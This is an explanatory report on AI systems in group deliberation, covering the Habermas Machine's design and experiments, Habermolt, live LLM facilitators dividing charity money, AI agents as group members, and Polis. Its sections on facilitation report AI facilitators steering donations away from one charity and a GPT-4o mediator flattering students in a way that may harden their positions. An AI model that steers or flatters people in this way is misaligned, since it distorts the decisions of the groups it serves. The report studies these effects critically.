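Suppose that five people consider whether to lower the voting age to 16, one of the questions in the study.

1. **Opinions.** Each person has five minutes to write a short paragraph in private, giving a view and usually some reasons.
2. **Candidates.** A language model reads all five paragraphs and writes 16 possible group statements.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second, smaller model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
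4. **Simulated election.** The system counts the five predicted rankings as votes and keeps the winning candidate. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners.
5. **Real election.** The participants read these statements and rank them. The system counts their votes by the same rule.
6. **Critiques.** Each person writes a private comment on the winning statement.
7. **Revision.** The system writes new statements, using the opinions, the first winner and the critiques. The participants rank these too.
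8. **Final choice.** Each person says whether he or she prefers the first winner or the revised one.

The whole round takes about fifteen minutes. Participants know that an algorithm writes the statements.

The researchers trained both models on data from 2,473 people, who discussed 1,630 questions in 578 groups. The first model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, and the second learned from their rankings. The second model gives each statement a score, r, for each person. The chance that a person prefers statement A to statement B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the model to fit these chances to the choices people made.

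This procedure always produces a winner. Participants can rank a statement last and criticise it, but they cannot block it, and in the final step they only say which of two statements they prefer. A Quaker clerk whose draft minute meets resistance can postpone the item, but the Habermas Machine has no equivalent option. A draft can win the vote without the members accepting it, and the researchers tried to measure acceptance separately by asking people how strongly they endorsed the winning draft.

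### How the system counts votes

Both the simulated and the real elections use a rule that Markus Schulze invented, which compares the options two at a time. An option that beats each of the others wins. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Wikimedia Foundation and the software project Debian among the organisations that use the rule.

If the options form a preference cycle, like the three uses for the co-operative's basement, the Schulze method rates each chain of victories by its weakest link. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by seven to two, B to C by six to three, and C to A by five to four. C beats A directly with five votes, but the weakest link in the chain from A through B to C has six, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A beats B with seven votes and the weakest link in the chain from B through C to A has only five, so A wins.

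The method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model easily produces. Suppose six of ten people favour a compromise that the model has worded in two slightly different ways. If everyone voted for a single favourite, the six might split evenly between the two versions and lose to an alternative with four votes. Under the Schulze method, both versions beat that alternative by six to four.

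It does much less to protect people who are outnumbered. Here five people score three statements out of ten:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of three people | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Score from each of the other two | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 29 | 35 | 24 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 7 | 2 |

S1 beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks it, even though two of the five people strongly dislike it. S2 has the highest total score and is the best choice for whoever is worst off, because nobody scores it below 7. A sociocratic facilitator would presumably also choose S2, since they look for a statement everyone can tolerate. The language model, opinions and candidate statements are the same in each case, so the counting rule alone can decide whether a "consensus" system sides with the majority.

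DeepMind researchers used predicted scores in a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine, and tried both adding them up and considering only the most dissatisfied person. In their 2026 assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up scores assumes one person's 7 means the same as another's, and rewards people who exaggerate. In the example, the three could also make S1 win on total score by falsely rating S2 at 1. Rankings avoid this particular problem, but they hide that some people only mildly prefer S1 while others find it close to intolerable.

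The rule can only choose from what the first model writes. If all 16 candidates resemble S2, even a strictly majoritarian count will produce a compromise. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond preventing exact duplicates, the 2024 system had no special mechanism to make the candidates represent the range of opinions in the group. Only experiments could therefore show how it treated minorities in practice.

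### What the experiments found

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mediators | 439 | AI statement or human statement | 56% preferred the AI's |
| Main experiments | 1,692 | Revised statement or first statement | 64–68% preferred the revised one |
| Withheld critiques | 245 | Revision with or without the critiques | People ranked the version with critiques higher |
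| Opinions only | 372 | Agreement before and after reading others' opinions | No change |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement before and after using the system | Agreement increased |

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for writing statements their groups preferred, but they were not professionals. The AI's lead over them was modest. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

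A separate panel of 155 people found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel found no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view. Clear writing may therefore account for much of the AI's advantage. A professional mediator might have done better than the study's amateur mediators, who did not get to revise their statements after hearing critiques.

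The critiques helped. People might prefer a revised statement simply because they have put more work into it, so in one experiment everyone wrote critiques, but the system used them only some of the time. Participants ranked the revisions higher when the system had used their critiques.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of the group on the smaller side of the question from the percentage on the larger side. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20, so one person joining the larger side raises the score by 40 points. In the main experiments, the average score rose by about eight points, roughly equivalent to one person joining the larger side in every fifth discussion. In the first of the three main experiments, the share of groups in which everybody took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When asked directly,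 however, participants said in 60% of rounds that their view had not changed.

People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not move closer together. The paper's summary says they "directly exchanged views", which sounds like a conversation, but they could not reply to each other. The experiment therefore shows that the mediated procedure did more than expose people to other opinions, but not whether the AI would reduce division more than an hour of face-to-face discussion. Views also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

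### What happened to minorities

Groups began with some disagreement in 77% of the discussions in the main experiments. To see which side the statements favoured, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. They drew a line between the numbers for a sentence agreeing with the proposal and those for a sentence disagreeing with it, then placed every opinion and group statement along that line. They could then estimate how much weight, w, each statement gave to the minority:

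statement's position = w × minority's position + (1 − w) × majority's position

The weight on the minority's position, w, was 0.29 in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. On a scale where the minority's position is 0 and the majority's is 10, the text would have moved from 7.1 to 6.4. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority and prompts critiques from the minority, which the revision then takes into account.

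This is encouraging, but it is an average, and the Schulze method guarantees nothing to the two people who dislike S1 in the example. The measure is also fairly crude, because a text's position on the line can show that it leans towards the minority's answer, but not whether it includes the minority's main reason.

People's opinions tended to move towards the majority, the opposite direction to the text. The larger side grew in 29–32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20–26%. The researchers tested whether seeing more statements that leaned towards the majority explained this shift, and found no significant relationship. Perhaps the majority's arguments were more persuasive, or people were uncomfortable learning that they were outnumbered. A group statement gives people a good idea of what the others think, even when everyone takes part in private.

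### Which part of the system mattered

The main experiments also tested versions of the system that lacked some of its components. According to Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. Writing well apparently mattered less than writing many drafts and predicting which one the group would like.

The small prediction model, with 1.4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), also outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model without special training for the task. In 2024, this suggested that a developer could not simply ask a chatbot to guess how people would vote. Both models are now old, so a developer would have to repeat the test with current models before assuming the same result.

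### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing platform, where people do small online tasks for pay. For a more representative sample, DeepMind worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits members for citizens' assemblies. The foundation found 200 people who together matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups, without the lectures and expert witnesses of an ordinary assembly.

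Agreement within groups increased about as much as in the other experiments. Different groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

A shift in the same direction across many groups could mean that they all recognised the better argument, or that the AI system steered them, since it wrote every group's statements. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the statements leaned towards it. They found no significant relationship, which counts against steering but does not rule it out. This check would make it hard to detect a lean that was similar in every group, or an effect from which arguments the system included. The virtual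 assembly also had no control group, so the cause of these shifts remains uncertain.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Some philosophers think the system is misnamed. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that its designers misread Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people must be open to agreement for a discussion to count as reasoned, but the discussion can be worthwhile without reaching it. Any conclusion, and even the procedure, must remain open to challenge. Palomo Hernández says the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the necessary product of deliberation and has failed if it does not produce it.

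Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement the system creates and whether it can include people with different moral views. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in working out their views through discussion.

The designers reply that a group statement can also record disagreement. In the 2024 paper, Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a text because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". In their 2026 assessment, they add that such a text could set the agenda for a later discussion. They also say there that the system should offer proposals for people to accept or reject, not binding policies. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that developers could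 also prompt the system to highlight where people disagree.

This answers only part of the objection. The system can describe a disagreement, but it selects the statement it predicts people will rank highest, so an honest account of a dispute will win only if people prefer it to a vaguer one that makes the dispute seem smaller. A different prompt would not change this unless the developers also changed what the prediction model rewards.

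Palomo Hernández also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, meaning it maximises the group's total satisfaction. That describes the 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine. In the five-person example, a utilitarian count would choose S2, whereas the Habermas Machine would choose S1. The underlying complaint still applies to both systems, because each takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best fits them. Participants often changed their views, but they never had to defend their reasons to someone who disagreed.

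### Endorsing a text and understanding other people

Two neighbours who approve the same paragraph about a noisy pub may still dislike each other and misunderstand why the other cares. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a BLOG@CACM post, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra criticises the 2024 study for not measuring trust, empathy or mutual respect between participants. The system may have helped people understand each other, or only found wording that avoided the problem. Sætra also worries that people who think of AI as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

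Tessler and colleagues respond with surveys from the original experiments. Participants felt that they had influenced the outcome in most discussions, often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a position. These answers give reason to doubt that the procedure was manipulative or empty, but they do not show what participants thought of each other, which was Sætra's main point. Tessler and colleagues accept that trust may matter later, when people have to put a proposal into practice, and say that further research is needed to determine how much.

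AI can also prepare people for a conversation instead of replacing it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to different kinds of preparation. Before the groups deliberated, some people talked through their own views with a chatbot that asked questions without recommending an answer, while others reflected without help or did not reflect at all.

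Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures how well people justify their views and respond to others. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had not reflected, and 0.27 higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the average group that had not reflected. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy towards people who disagreed with them, and a better understanding of those people's reasoning.

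Revel's trial shows that AI can improve deliberation without keeping people apart. It did not compare the chatbot with the Habermas Machine, so it cannot show which is better. A group could also use both methods, talking first and then asking the AI to draft a statement.

### Questions, facts and stakes

The researchers wrote 175 questions, used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 more, and kept about 5,500 after removing those that seemed unsafe or likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that AI and a few designers therefore controlled the agenda. That is a fair description of the experiments, but the problem is easy to fix. As Palomo Hernández acknowledges, the system would work just as well on questions the participants chose.

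A lack of information is harder to fix. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a sample assessment of how democratic the Habermas Machine is, which notes that the system looks for common ground among people who are already informed and does nothing to inform them. The system also doesn't check facts, so if all five people believe that a policy will cost nothing, the group statement may present this as fact. The paper recommends using the system only as part of a larger process with carefully selected participants. It also mentions expert testimony as a safeguard that existing assemblies use.

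The discussions also had no consequences. Participants who endorsed a statement on childcare did not have to pay for it, organise it or defend it to neighbours who disagreed. Each group spent about fifteen minutes on a question and never returned to it, so nobody knows whether the agreements would have lasted a month. Members of a Quaker meeting or a sociocratic circle, by contrast, usually have to live with their decisions and continue as a group.

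### What the designers consider unproved

In 2026 Tessler and colleagues still listed political stakes as an open question. They do not know whether taking part would make people feel better represented, or whether trust in the system could survive a political fight. They also have doubts about participants' good faith, since the system assumes that people describe their views sincerely.

Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The respondents judged the idea without seeing any AI output. People might become more willing after trying a good system, but an organiser first has to persuade them to come.

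If the prediction model predicts some people's preferences from their writing more accurately than others', the simulated election will represent those people better, even though everyone has one vote. Tessler and colleagues mention that this could disadvantage people who do not write standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the system's predictions. This would resemble reading out a draft minute, except that participants would correct the system's predictions about them as well as its draft.

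The experiments also do not show that the system works for large groups, although one of its designers' main hopes is that it will ease Fishkin's trilemma. Current models can process thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that pleases a thousand people may have little substance, and no participant could easily check it against everyone's opinions.

Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these into ten cluster statements, and then combine those into one final statement. People could inspect the text at every stage. However, repeated majority decisions can reduce the number of people needed to win. If six people can determine a table's statement, six tables a cluster's, and six clusters the final one, then in the worst case 216 of the 1,000 people could determine the final statement.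 The designers would need a counting rule that protects minorities at each stage, or a final vote by everyone.

### Successors on newer models

Later researchers have tried to change what the Habermas Machine optimises. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses Llama 3.1, a more recent model, to search for a statement that serves the least satisfied participant. It tests this on opinions from the Habermas Machine's dataset. For each person, it measures how unlikely a model instructed to express exactly that person's opinion would be to produce the group statement, and judges the statement by the worst result. The same reasoning favours S2 in the five-person example, although this measure is only a rough substitute for asking people.

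*Generative Social Choice* (2025) replaces the single statement with a separate one for each group of like-minded people, and instructs the model to take one clear position in each rather than list several. In the example, it might give S1 to the three people and S3 to the two. This would represent a divided group more accurately, but the group would still have to decide what to do.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in removing people from the discussion. The team built a public website on which each user has an AI agent, a program that acts on the user's behalf. The agent interviews its user, then writes opinions, drafts group statements and ranks other agents' drafts, often while the user is away. The website uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from these rankings.

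Low and colleagues compared this method with nine others on ten discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the users by comparing it with a statement that a single model had written from all the opinions at once. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement.

| Method | Judged more representative than the single model's text | Usefulness to a policymaker (1–5) |
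|---|---|---|
| Agents draft and rank, Schulze count | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| Single model told to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

Each cell gives the two judges' results. Low and colleagues conclude that a text cannot be both highly representative and specific, because naming a deadline or a responsible official will lose some people's support. This is plausible, and Quaker clerks would recognise the problem. But the second judge rated the specific text as representing people well, so the evidence for a trade-off is weaker than Low and colleagues suggest. No human users rated the statements.

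Replacing the Schulze method with another way of counting the same rankings made little difference. But both methods ignore how strongly people feel, and both would choose S1 in the five-person example, so the result doesn't show that counting rules are unimportant.

None of these three projects repeated DeepMind's comparison with human mediators. Habermolt's results do suggest that it is risky to rely on people to correct what AI writes for them. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had substantial information about their users. Users could edit any opinion, and a weekly email invited them to check one of their agent's recent actions, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents on the website had submitted opinions ever revised one. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, asked every participant for a critique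 before it produced a final statement.

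## AI facilitators and AI members in live discussion

In the Habermas Machine experiments, people wrote to an AI system and did not reply to one another. Members of a live discussion can argue among themselves and ignore an AI facilitator, which may reduce its influence on the result. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested live facilitation with real money. Facilitators made no clear difference to how closely groups agreed, but they seem to have changed where some of the money went.

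### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

In November 2025, 879 participants (a few of whom took part twice) met in text chats in groups of three to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each about a different set of three charities. Before and after each discussion, members privately divided a budget among those three charities. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more influence over the real donations, so everyone had a reason to agree.

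The first experiment had 204 participants and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same brief instructions. The second had 675 participants and used only Gemini. Each group in the second experiment had one discussion without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised people's views, and one with a troubleshooting facilitator. The troubleshooter looked for specific problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing before anybody had given a reason.

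The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. A group of three produces nine numbers, one for each member and charity, and alpha compares two averages:

α = 1 − (average squared difference between two members on the same charity) ÷ (average squared difference between any two of the nine numbers)

The score runs from 0 to 100 and equals (300α + 100)/4, with negative results counted as 0. Suppose three members divide their budgets 60/20/20, 50/30/20 and 40/40/20. The squared difference between two members' shares for the same item averages 133, and the squared difference between any two of the nine shares averages 450. Alpha is therefore 1 − 133/450, or about 0.70, and the score is 78. Three identical splits would score 100.

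This score can mislead when a group spreads its money evenly. Splits of 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score 0, although the members are only one percentage point apart. The researchers also measured the plain distance between members' splits. This distance shrank by similar amounts with and without a facilitator, so the main result does not depend on how the score treats even splits.

| Second experiment, averages | No facilitator | Summariser | Troubleshooter |
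|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement score afterwards | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Agreement rose slightly more with the summariser than without a facilitator, and slightly less with the troubleshooter, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment had enough groups to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, but at least half of the unaided discussions ended in perfect agreement, which left facilitators little to improve. Groups with a real conflict of interest, or with more than five minutes to work through one, might benefit more.

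### Where the money moved

Participants gave the Global Fund for Women a smaller share of the budget after discussions with either facilitator than after unaided discussions. The share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the troubleshooter and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. If the fund would otherwise have received a third of the budget, a 5.5-point drop would mean losing about a sixth of its money. Nobody intended this steering, and both facilitators had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

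After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. In one chat from the first experiment, one member had chosen a 40/40/20 split between two animal charities and an orphans' charity, and another had chosen 50/50/0 but was willing to change. The Gemini facilitator restated both splits, and the first member offered to accept 50/50/0. The facilitator then asked three times whether people were comfortable with that split, until everyone had said yes. It also invited someone to argue for giving the orphans' charity a small share, but nobody did.

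All three members preferred animals, so they might have reached the same result without the facilitator. Still, once the facilitator stated the split as the group's likely decision, that split had the same advantage as a Quaker clerk's draft minute. Repetition may explain why the facilitators had larger effects on charities that people disagreed about more. It does not explain why the women's fund lost money, since repeating an unusually generous proposal could just as easily have helped it.

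The researchers planned the analyses of agreement and preference in advance, but the steering analysis was exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had eighteen chances to find a difference. The result for the women's fund (p < 0.001) would still be significant after correcting for this. But the test compared what people gave after the discussion, so chance differences in what they had wanted beforehand may have contributed. If the test also treated each member as independent, it overstated the certainty, because the three members of each group had just agreed on a split.

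In the first experiment, Gemini seemed to raise donations to an animal charity, but that experiment had no comparison group of unaided discussions. Neither experiment included a human facilitator, so they can't show whether a person summing up would have steered the groups less. The 5.5-point difference is good evidence that steering can happen within five minutes, but it doesn't reliably indicate how large the effect usually is.

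### Feeling included

Participants in the second experiment tended to prefer having a facilitator. In explaining why, they mentioned inclusion in 90 comments favouring the summariser and 106 favouring the troubleshooter. Yet messages were no more evenly spread among members than in discussions without a facilitator, even though the troubleshooter invited quieter members to speak on about 250 occasions.

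The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence that participants felt more included is weaker than the phrase suggests. It comes from the comments of people who liked having a facilitator. All participants rated how far they had felt heard after every discussion, and the averages were almost the same with and without a facilitator. The researchers also say that participants trusted the process more with a facilitator, although none of the survey questions were about trust.

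Counting messages is a crude measure of inclusion, because someone who writes "I agree" five times counts as much as someone who gives five reasons. A five-minute chat among three people also has less inequality to correct than a discussion among ten, where several members may say nothing.

People may like a facilitator that leaves them less room to talk. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per discussion, while the three humans together wrote about 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 226 words, and the humans in its groups wrote slightly more than those in GPT-5 mini's groups, but participants preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini.

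### Sharing what each member knows

A larger experiment found the opposite gap between what participants felt and what researchers measured. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three cities to host a sporting event. The researchers gave each of the five members a different set of facts, chosen so that every set favoured the same wrong city. A group could identify the best city only by pooling its members' facts.

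Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single reminder to share information. In others, the facilitator was either an extra participant or GPT-4o, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds.

| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

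The AI got more people to contribute, probably because it addressed individuals directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. But members did not feel they had contributed more. Some found the direct requests helpful, while one felt "singled out". The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so trained facilitators might have done better.

Groups with the AI brought up about three more of the thirty facts than groups without it, but their decisions were no better. The differences in the second row of the table are small enough to be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues think people kept favouring the city they first preferred, even after hearing facts that supported a different one.

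Córdova and colleagues had more success with their hiring exercise, in which each of the three members had information favoring a different candidate. These groups had an open disagreement to settle, whereas members in the city experiment all shared the same mistake. The AI in the hiring exercise could also challenge a hasty agreement.

But Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a third member joining two who were already right. That is still useful in a hiring committee that must be unanimous, but it is not the same as improving the members' judgement.

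In half of the facilitated groups in that experiment, members shared one AI facilitator. In the other half, each member received private messages from an AI. Both arrangements led 26 of 46 groups to the right candidate, but participants preferred the shared facilitator, and some disliked the idea of colleagues getting different messages. In a real dispute they would have good reason to worry, because nobody could check whether the AI was giving each side the same account.

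### Four things to measure

| Experiment | Satisfaction | Agreement | Participation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* | People preferred a facilitator | No clear change | No more equal | Less money for one charity |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Similar ratings of the discussion | About 90% of all groups unanimous | More groups heard from everyone | No clear change |
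| Córdova and colleagues | Similar ratings of the discussion | More unanimous votes | No more equal | More correct choices |

No column predicts the others, so developers need to measure all four. They may be tempted to rely on satisfaction because it is easy to measure and companies already use people's ratings to train language models. If developers select a facilitator this way, it could become more pleasant without becoming fairer, and satisfied users would have no reason to complain.

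Steering is the hardest to notice from inside a meeting. Three people who give a charity 25% of their budget cannot know that similar groups without a facilitator would have given it 30%. An organisation that holds many meetings could run some without the AI, or with a different model, and compare the decisions. It should also record members' preferences beforehand, so that it does not mistake a difference between groups for an effect of the facilitator. A committee that meets once cannot make this comparison, which is a reason to let its members see and correct the AI's wording of their conclusion.

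### Moderators that say very little

An automated moderator has fewer opportunities to steer a group if it does not discuss the subject. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford video platform, built for Fishkin's deliberative polls, that more than 30,000 people had used by the end of 2025. Groups ideally have 8 to 15 members. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets 45 seconds. The software prompts people who have been silent for about three minutes, and the group votes on when to move to the next topic. The software does not summarise the discussion or try to produce consensus.

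In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people to discuss policy in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted similarly in all three conditions, and an audio-only trial in Nepal mostly supported this finding.

These trials involved larger groups and longer discussions than the charity experiments, and they included the human comparison those experiments lacked. Opinions shifted similarly in that comparison, which is some reassurance that the moderator did not steer people, since steering should have produced a different pattern. But similar shifts do not show that participation was equally fair. The trials also mainly tested a queue, a timer and a prepared agenda, so a talkative AI facilitator might have different effects.

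Even a simple queue requires choosing between kinds of fairness. After early tests, the platform's designers chose the visible queue over a weighted one that would have been slightly more equitable but harder for participants to understand.

The Stanford platform uses AI to track which of the organisers' prepared arguments a group has discussed least, and some prompts ask a quiet member about one of them. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that identified missing arguments and added them to a chat itself. In two experiments the bot widened the range of arguments, and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference. Participants should still be told, but this may do little to limit such a bot's influence. With the Stanford approach, outsiders can check a fixed list of arguments for bias before the discussion starts.

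### Preparing people for a conflict

Mediators often speak to each side separately before bringing them together. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student prepared for eight to ten minutes, twenty with an AI mediator based on GPT-4o and eighteen with a professional human mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts in both groups, as did confidence that the dispute could end well for everyone.

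However, students who had talked to a human rated the three issues as less important afterwards, by an average of 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to the AI rated them 0.20 points more important. The AI had affirmed what students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate of 18.9%. The AI may have made students feel better prepared but less willing to compromise.

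Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm people less and challenge vague answers. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, unlike with the first version, but trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. A mediator that challenges people may well prepare them better even if they rate it lower. However, Bergen and Kraus did not report whether these students became more flexible, and no student in either study went on to negotiate, so the link between flattery and stubbornness remains a plausible guess based on small groups.

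### AI agents as members of the group

An AI agent can also take part as a member with the same role as everyone else. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested this with students in China. The agents did not represent anyone.

Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same abstract figure made of geometric shapes. Members worked in new random pairs in each of 40 rounds. Both partners described the figure in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The students earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

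Over time, groups tended to settle on a common way of describing the figure. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were in the final round, with 1 meaning identical:

| AI agents | Humans | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group converged slightly more than humans did alone, and it settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve, the humans and agents favored different styles of description, and the group converged less. With eighteen, it converged strongly again, but on the agents' style, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

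The groups with three and eighteen agents reached similar levels of convergence, but people in the group with eighteen agreed less with the final description. They had a financial reason to copy wording they did not like. Workplace staff could likewise adopt an AI system's categories without agreeing with them, because everyone else's documents use them.

Chen and colleagues also varied the agents' behaviour in groups with eight agents. They calculated the ratio of the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the words. A ratio above 1 means the agents shaped the ideas more than the words.

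| Eight agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Influence on ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to keep their own wording | About 10% lower | 1.30 |
| Told to copy their partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Smaller, weaker model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents made it harder for the group to converge but had more influence over its ideas. The weaker model was less consistent from round to round, so the humans had less of a fixed position to move towards and converged more among themselves.

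The agents also started with an advantage, because they all ran on the same model and their initial descriptions were much more alike than the humans'. Eight copies of one model are therefore not independent, and counting them as eight members gives one developer's product eight voices. Groups that admit AI agents could count all copies of a model as one member, or let agents speak without counting them when testing for agreement.

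The exact proportions are less certain. Each row in the two tables describes a single group, so one early remark that caught on could have changed the result. The group with eighteen agents had only six humans. The students were also writing in English at universities in China, and some may have borrowed the agents' phrases because they sounded fluent. It would take several groups at each proportion to show whether convergence drops when a third of the members are AI agents and recovers when three quarters are.

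## AI in public consultations and assemblies

A government that wants to hear from thousands of people cannot put them all in one chat with a facilitator. Polis, an open-source website that several governments have used, avoids this problem by having participants vote on short statements without being able to reply to them. Newer tools use language models to sort and summarise what people say, and one project lets AI agents take part while their users are away.

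### How Polis finds agreement

In the Polis software, an organiser poses a question and usually writes some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the software's founders, explain in *Polis* that leaving out replies makes it harder for anyone to take the conversation off topic.

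The software records each vote as 1, −1 or 0 in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It fills the gaps with the average vote on that statement and ignores people who voted fewer than seven times. Principal component analysis then compresses the columns into two, keeping as much of the variation as possible, so that the remaining participants can be placed on a map. People who voted alike are near each other on the map, and a clustering program divides the participants into two to five opinion groups.

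To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, then multiplies those shares together. It calculates each share as (agree votes + 1) ÷ (all votes + 2), so a statement without votes starts at one half. Suppose 1,000 people split into two groups and all vote on two statements:

| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
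| Statement A | 95% agree | 10% agree | 86.5% agree | 0.10 |
| Statement B | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.49 |

By a simple count, A ranks above B, but Polis ranks B much higher because both groups support it. The Habermas Machine's counting rule does not protect minorities in this way.

This protection works only if the software identifies the minority as a separate group. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis found two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which it reported a number. It updates the groups as votes arrive, so the result depends partly on earlier groupings. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched Polis's in only 70 of 112 conversations. Where the two differed, the recalculated number was usually higher. Neither number is necessarily correct,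 but if Polis merges a small third group into a larger one, a statement can score well even though the third group rejects it.

In a typical Polis conversation, each participant votes on about 33 of 128 statements. The software also influences which ones they see, and it tends to show statements that earlier voters liked. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise similar, one that all ten people accepted gets 121 times the weight of one that all ten rejected. This saves people from reading bad suggestions, but an unpopular idea gets little chance to persuade anyone.

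It may also make a group look more united than it is. About 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. A software fault removed the weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, and Gelauff suggests using conversations from that period to test how much difference the weighting makes.

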